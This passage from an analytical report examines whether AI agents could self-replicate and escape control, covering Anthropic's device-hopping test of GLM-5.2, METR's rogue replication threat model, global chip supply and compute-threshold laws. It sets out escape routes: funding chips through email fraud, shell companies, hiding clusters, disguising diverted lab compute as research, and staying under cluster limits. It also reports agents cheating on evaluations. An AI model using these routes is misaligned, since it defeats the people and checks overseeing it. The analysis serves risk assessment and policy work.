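The most complete test used eight rented machines that imitated Android devices. An agent had to move from one to the next, transfer files and start a model on each. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's 744-billion-parameter model, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but did not use this option well. Models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also complete the sequence, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

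Two features of the design made success easier. First, the machines required no authentication, so the agent only had to connect. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes the researchers as saying that this makes their result an upper bound on success in the real world. Second, GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B on each imitation device instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices could not hold it. This was not self-replication by the Fudan definition, which requires the copy to do everything the original can do.

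The distinction matters for premise 5 because switching off the server that ran GLM-5.2 would have left the eight machines with a small model from 2024 and no agent able to continue. Air and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 4.6 has the same limitation.

GLM-5.2 could not have moved onto TV boxes the way Gemma did. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 372 gigabytes over 78 layers, or almost 4.8 gigabytes per layer, so a box with 4 gigabytes cannot hold even one layer. Each layer would have to be split between boxes, which would then have to exchange more data for every token.

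None of the models that finish the sequence therefore fit on the cheap devices. Anthropic says the minimum ability needed for the job is still greater than the maximum these devices can hold. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the company acknowledged it had not demonstrated an autonomous system spreading between real household devices.

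### The projection for the end of 2026

Anthropic projected that a model of about 30 billion parameters would reach the level needed for replication by the end of 2026. It based this on the past rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general measure of ability. According to the Straits Times report, the company expects small replicators that carry their own weights to follow soon afterwards.

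The Palisade results give this some support, since one small Qwen model sometimes copied itself although its predecessor of the same size never did. Inherited notes could also reduce how capable each agent needs to be.

The projected date is uncertain, however. Only one open-weight model passed Anthropic's test, so the capability needed could lie anywhere between that of GLM-5.2 and that of the best model that failed. The projection also assumes that a small model with GLM-5.2's score on a general index would match it at a long task. That may not hold, because Epoch AI warns that developers tune small models more closely to benchmarks. METR found that the pace of progress has doubled for Anthropic's own models, but small open-weight models may not be speeding up as much.

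Even if a small model reaches that level on time, it will have matched GLM-5.2 only on machines that required no password. Real defences would raise the minimum requirement, but nobody has measured by how much. A more capable model of the same size would also still write 0.39 tokens per second on the same hardware.

### The sceptics and the replies

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis. Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate* quotes him as finding more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in an otherwise interesting paper. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, so a reader has reason to discount its choice of emphasis. There is less reason to discount the measurements, since they include several results that count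 against the alarm, such as the speed of 0.39 tokens per second and the failure of every small model to finish.

Others object that model weights are too big to move unnoticed. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, has pointed out how conspicuous a 100-gigabyte transfer would be on a network. This objection is strong for replicators like Palisade's larger one, whose model takes up 119 gigabytes, but weaker for small models. At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3.5-9B takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, roughly as much as a high-definition film, and a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download it in six minutes.

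An attacker can also download the weights from a public website instead of sending them from one stolen machine to another. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face without any suggestion from the researchers. Hugging Face is popular, so such a download looks much like ordinary use. Running a model across many devices is harder to hide because the devices have to exchange data for every token. Tom's Hardware expects this traffic to be very easy to detect.

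Tom's Hardware also compares the replicator with ordinary worms, which can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines within minutes, while a model on TV boxes would need days to set itself up on a single machine. An attacker who only wants to infect as many devices as possible has little reason to add a language model. The model is useful when a worm encounters something its programmer did not foresee, and Tom's Hardware considers a hybrid more practical, with ordinary code for routine work and a model for exceptions. Slow hardware would then be less of an obstacle. If each new machine needed only 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the 15 boxes could handle nearly seven machines a day.

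Hijacking consumer devices would give an agent little computing power. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than 2 million devices, mostly Android TV boxes, and Anthropic estimates that a similar fleet would have the computing capacity of about 40 H100 GPUs.

Kimwolf is also part of the reply to the sceptics, because it shows that people leave very large numbers of devices like these exposed. Centrum.cz reports that some cheap boxes leave the factory without proper authentication. The open machines in Anthropic's test were therefore unrealistic as a model of most computers, but less so for the worst TV boxes. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told the same news agency as Martin that the results worried him despite the controlled conditions, because there may be no single place to shut down a worm that improvises and doesn't depend on a central service.

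Removal is still possible. La Nouvelle Tribune cites Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices. Where internet providers cut off infected customers until they had dealt with the problem, 92 per cent of infections were gone within 14 days, against 74 per cent where nobody notified the customers. Losing 92 per cent in 14 days means halving about every four days. On Anthropic's estimates, a replicator on TV boxes would need from just over one day to about six days for each installation. At the slow end it would lose machines faster than it could replace them, but at the fast end it might keep up. A model that can adapt might also avoid the signs that providers look for, but no experiment has tested this.

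Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats Anthropic's scenario as a hypothetical worth studying and says its likelihood is unknown. *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the threat as less novel than it seems. That is fair for the spreading, given the Mirai and Kimwolf botnets.

Other routes may be likelier than cheap household devices. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic's researchers on two of them, a powerful hacking model that breaches data centres and a model that "scams people for compute credits". The models AISI tested were already strong at obtaining compute. GLM-5.2, which did complete Anthropic's sequence, runs in compressed form on eight A100s that rent for roughly $190 to $380 a day. An agent that could steal or earn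 that much would not have to wait for small models to improve, though it would still have to keep its account open and keep up its payments.

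## How much hardware a dangerous system would need, and how much exists

An agent that can pay for only one server is a limited danger, because the server runs a few dozen agents at most and the building's owners can switch it off. A population of agents spread over thousands of servers could replace the ones it lost. Whether a system could grow that large depends on how many chips it would need, how many exist and who controls them.

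### METR's threat model

METR worked through this possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). In outline, its scenario has four stages:

1. A model's weights get out of the developer's control through theft, a leak, open publication or the model's own actions.
2. Some copies run without human control and earn money.
3. They spend the money on chips, which run more copies.
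4. They hide the chips well enough to survive attempts to shut them down, and the population grows large enough to do serious harm.

For open-weight models, the developer completes the first stage by publishing the weights. For the second stage, METR considered business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and persuades an employee to send money to the wrong account. It estimated that agents with 5 per cent of this market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

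The FBI's figures give a somewhat lower number. In 2023 the FBI received 21,489 complaints about this fraud, with losses of about $2.9 billion. Five per cent of those losses would be $145 million a year, from roughly three successful frauds a day. Many victims never report their losses to the FBI, so METR's figure is a plausible estimate of what 5 per cent of the market is worth. But it doesn't show that agents could take that share from experienced human criminals, or keep the money once banks started freezing transfers.

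Chips are the third stage, and METR used 10,000 H100-equivalents as its threshold for a large population. Renting that many would cost $220 million to $350 million a year at the H100 rental prices Air and colleagues give. The income METR estimates would roughly cover this. The $145 million from the FBI's figures would rent between 4,100 and 6,600 H100s for a year.

An AI system has no legal standing, so it cannot sign a contract or pass an identity check in its own name. METR thought agents could probably get around basic checks through shell companies. They could also buy gaming cards from ordinary shops, and METR estimated that such cards made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running models. Holding GLM-5.2 in memory at 4 bits per parameter would take at least 12 RTX 5090s, costing up to $30,000. Somebody would have to receive and install the cards, so this route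 needs human helpers, who may not know whom they are working for.

Hijacking cheap household devices would not give AI agents the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. Going by Anthropic's estimate for a fleet the size of the Kimwolf botnet, that would take about 500 million devices.

In the fourth stage, METR imagined a decentralised network of small, hidden clusters. After speaking to specialists, it concluded that agents could probably hide most of them if they competently used known methods of staying anonymous. Electricity use partly supports this. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data centre's total draw at roughly twice that of its chips. 10,000 H100s on one site would need about 14 megawatts, which a power company would certainly notice. A single server with eight of them needs about 11 kilowatts, as much as nine average American homes, and could sit in a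 small workshop. But the agents would need 1,250 such workshops to house all 10,000 chips, and every landlord, accomplice and supplier could lead to their discovery.

METR's researchers disagreed about whether weak agents, those less capable than skilled people, would ever reach 10,000 H100-equivalents. The answer largely depends on how the agents' income changes as they multiply. If 10,000 H100-equivalents run about 28,000 agents, as calculated below, each agent has to earn $21 to $34 a day to cover its hardware rent. A few agents might manage that easily by choosing careless victims. Thousands of agents would run out of such victims, and companies would start checking payments more carefully, so the average income could fall below the rent before the population got large. Weak agents would then have fewer alternatives than stronger ones, which could move on to other work, including lawful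 work.

METR has since looked beyond this one scenario. In its *Progress Report* (2025), it said it aimed to produce the first comprehensive assessments of near-term risk from loss of control across the industry. Its later work includes a report, discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, on "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, where a system does not have to earn money or find chips.

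### The world's stock of AI chips

Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the time, and if they take six months, about 12 million were.

Epoch AI converts other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as 2.3 H100s. The total covers AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, including chips that have since been retired. Most of the underlying estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low.

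The stock tripled in 2025, which means that companies bought about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If that growth continued through 2026, buyers would add another 33 million H100-equivalents and bring the total sold to about 53 million. Other evidence supports this extrapolation. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a tenth of everything sold worldwide up to the end of 2025.

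*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, projects about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. The projection starts from 20 million in mid-2026, but Epoch AI gives that number for six months earlier, so the projection may be low if growth continues at the same rate.

Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million, according to a New York Times figure quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese estimate, so the true number is probably higher.

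### How many agents the chips could run

Dividing the stock by the hardware that one agent needs gives a rough idea of how many agents the world could run. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- All 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 run agents and do nothing else.
- Every agent uses the same model, and agents on one server share a single set of weights.
- Qwen3.6-27B needs one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which has room for 26 agents with a cache of 1 gigabyte each.
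- GLM-5.2 needs a server like the one with eight AMD MI325X chips, which counts as about 11 H100-equivalents and has room for 1.56 million tokens of records.
- A model ten times the size of GLM-5.2 needs seven servers with eight H200s each, or 56 H100-equivalents, and runs only one agent.

| Model | H100-equivalents per set of weights | Agents sharing them | Agents on 16 million | Agents on 10,000 |
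|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | 26 | 416 million | 260,000 |
| GLM-5.2, records of 50,000 tokens | 11 | 31 | 45 million | 28,000 |
| GLM-5.2, records of 500,000 tokens | 11 | 3 | 4.4 million | 2,700 |
| Ten times GLM-5.2 | 56 | 1 | 290,000 | 180 |

When METR published its threat model, its mark of 10,000 chips was about 1 in 670 of the chips sold. It was 1 in 1,600 of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, and would be about 1 in 5,300 of the 53 million that companies may have bought by the end of 2026. An AI population of fixed size would therefore need a shrinking share of the world's chips.

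The memory assumption could make the counts for GLM-5.2 much too high. The MI325X has an unusually large memory for its speed. A TPUv7 has 192 gigabytes, or about 83 for each H100-equivalent, so after loading the 8-bit weights, 11 H100-equivalents of TPUv7s would have only about a seventh as much room for cache as MI325Xs with the same total speed.

Newer Nvidia chips, however, can serve more agents. Epoch AI has built an index of how many agents a chip can serve when each agent has 262,000 tokens in its cache. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity by this measure grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that, according to the index, one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, can serve eight times as many requests as an H200, though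 its advantage in arithmetic is much smaller. The index measures theoretical capacity, and in a test with the open-weight model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted rate.

These errors could easily change a count by a factor of five, but they don't change the comparison between the two right-hand columns. Any population that fits on 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit on the world's chips more than a thousand times over.

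AI agents could do harm with fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face had each used a model like GLM-5.2, they would have needed between 250 and 2,600, depending on the length of their records. Renting that many H100s costs between $15,000 and $250,000 a day. This is a rough guide to scale, not an estimate of what the attack cost, because OpenAI supplied the hardware and its models may be much larger than GLM-5.2. Even so, a criminal group with a few million dollars could probably afford a short operation of similar size. METR's mark of 10,000 is more relevant to a population of agents that has to survive for years.

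### Inside and outside a laboratory

A system inside a laboratory starts with chips that are already running its weights. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent interval | 10,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 0.6% |
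| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 0.6% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 0.8% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 1.0% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 1.6% |

A system that diverted less than 2 per cent of any of these developers' chips would reach METR's mark without earning any money. It might be able to pass the extra work off as research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Researchers start and stop many experiments, so an unfamiliar job would probably attract less attention on their machines than on those serving customers.

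80,000 Hours suggests that a model might seek the extra chips because developers reward models for solving problems by whatever means they can find. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". More computing power helps with many tasks, so a model that behaves this way might take it even if it isn't trying to escape. ROME's cryptocurrency mining may have been a small example of this.

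A system inside a laboratory runs on hardware that somebody else controls. The laboratory can inspect the jobs on its chips and stop them all at once, as OpenAI did when it halted training runs in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all their chips, so a cloud company could cut the power even if the laboratory noticed nothing wrong. The system can get access to 10,000 chips much more easily than one outside, but it cannot keep using them if the owner objects. For premise 5 to hold, it would eventually have to leave, and then it would have to get chips on the same market as any outsider.

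### Whether outsiders could be shut out

Excluding an AI agent from computing power looks feasible because five American companies own most of the chips. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If the five companies checked every large customer carefully, an agent would lose access to most of the supply. Governments can also restrict rentals. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes new curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in data centres across South-East Asia.

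The share of the world's computing power available to rent on the open market may shrink too. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock has tripled each year. If Anthropic and OpenAI together started with a fifth of the total and kept growing at OpenAI's rate, they would use about 80 per cent of it within five years. Epoch AI offers this calculation only as an illustration.

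The argument against exclusion is that the population needs so few chips. The five companies did not own 29 per cent of chips at the end of 2025. That share came to 5.8 million H100-equivalents, 580 times the 10,000 the population would need. The large cloud companies also make their money by renting chips to others, and an agent with a shell company would look much like any other start-up. Smugglers have continued to get export-controlled chips into China despite a determined American effort to stop them. Their work is easier than an agent's because they are people with companies and bank accounts, but an agent with money could pay people like them.

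Complete exclusion therefore seems unlikely, but partial exclusion would still help. A population that loses a tenth of its machines every month has to replace them while still paying for the rest. Better checks would slow its growth and raise its costs, and each new rental would give investigators another chance to find it.

### The shortage of 2026

Chips were scarce for most of 2026. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion that year, but its customers still wanted more.

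Rents rose as a result. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's finding that renting an H200 cost 160 per cent more than in January and an H100 35 per cent more. An agent with the same income could rent only 38 per cent as many H200s as in January, or 74 per cent as many H100s. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that customers renewing long rentals of older chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate.

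This hurts a population that pays for its own chips, because it has to outbid companies that earn billions of dollars from theirs. It has much less effect on a population that pays for access to a model. Kress also said that token prices had fallen nearly 60 per cent since May, so the same money bought about two and a half times as many tokens.

The shortage may already be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Parekh wrote on 30 November that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 29 per cent, from $15.50 to about $11. He expects the curbs on Chinese companies to free up more chips. If high prices are the only barrier to renting chips, that barrier could disappear within months. Sellers with unsold servers also have less reason to turn away unfamiliar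 customers.

Electricity limits the large developers more than it would limit a hidden population. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Running 10,000 H100s would take less than a two-thousandth of that. A developer that wants another gigawatt at one site has to wait for power lines and transformers, and may face local opposition. A population scattered over hundreds of small sites could use ordinary grid connections. Power shortages would affect it mainly by slowing data centre construction, which would keep rental prices high.

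### Compute as a legal limit

Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need special attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold.

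California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report to the state on catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

Neither law bans a model for exceeding the threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement that would. Its 2025 draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would also have to keep it in a facility that inspectors monitor.

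As algorithms improve, the same ability takes less computing, so systems that have it can fall below a fixed threshold. The table applies the threefold and sixfold yearly rates used earlier to an ability that first took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4. It also shows how long 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would take to reach each threshold.

| Limit | Time on 10,000 H100s | Years until the ability fits under the limit, at 3-fold | At 6-fold |
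|---|---|---|---|
| California, 10²⁶ | 290 days | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| European Union, 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| MIRI, 10²⁴ | 3 days | 5.7 | 3.5 |

Supporters of thresholds can reply that the most capable models will still exceed them, because leading developers use the computing power saved by better algorithms to train better models. That is a good defence if the aim is to watch the most capable models, but not if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, since smaller developers will later reach that level without crossing the threshold. Both laws provide for officials to revisit their thresholds, but cutting a threshold to a third every year would soon cover hundreds of harmless models. MIRI's draft tries to limit the efficiency gains themselves by also restricting research on better algorithms, which would be far harder to enforce than a limit on hardware.

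Models below the European threshold can already do some of the things described in the previous section. By the 6*ND* rule, a model with 40 billion active parameters, such as GLM-5.2, crosses 10²⁵ FLOP only after about 42 trillion tokens of training. Z.ai said it used 28.5 trillion tokens in the first stage of training GLM-5, an earlier model in the same family, or about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Later training adds to this, but GLM-5.2 may well fall below the European threshold and is almost certainly below the Californian one. It nevertheless completed Anthropic's eight-machine sequence. MIRI's limit would have prevented its training.

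Limits on training can't affect weights that people have already downloaded, but a limit on cluster size could, because the weights are useless without chips to run them. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s works well as a barrier to training, since a cluster that size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. It is a much weaker barrier to running a finished model, because 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold GLM-5.2 at 8 bits and serve a number of agents. A population of agents could reach METR's mark with 625 such clusters, none of them above the limit. Inspectors might treat the network as one illegal cluster, but they would have to find it first. MIRI's draft would help by having governments track new chips from the factory onwards, though the millions already sold would be harder to account for.
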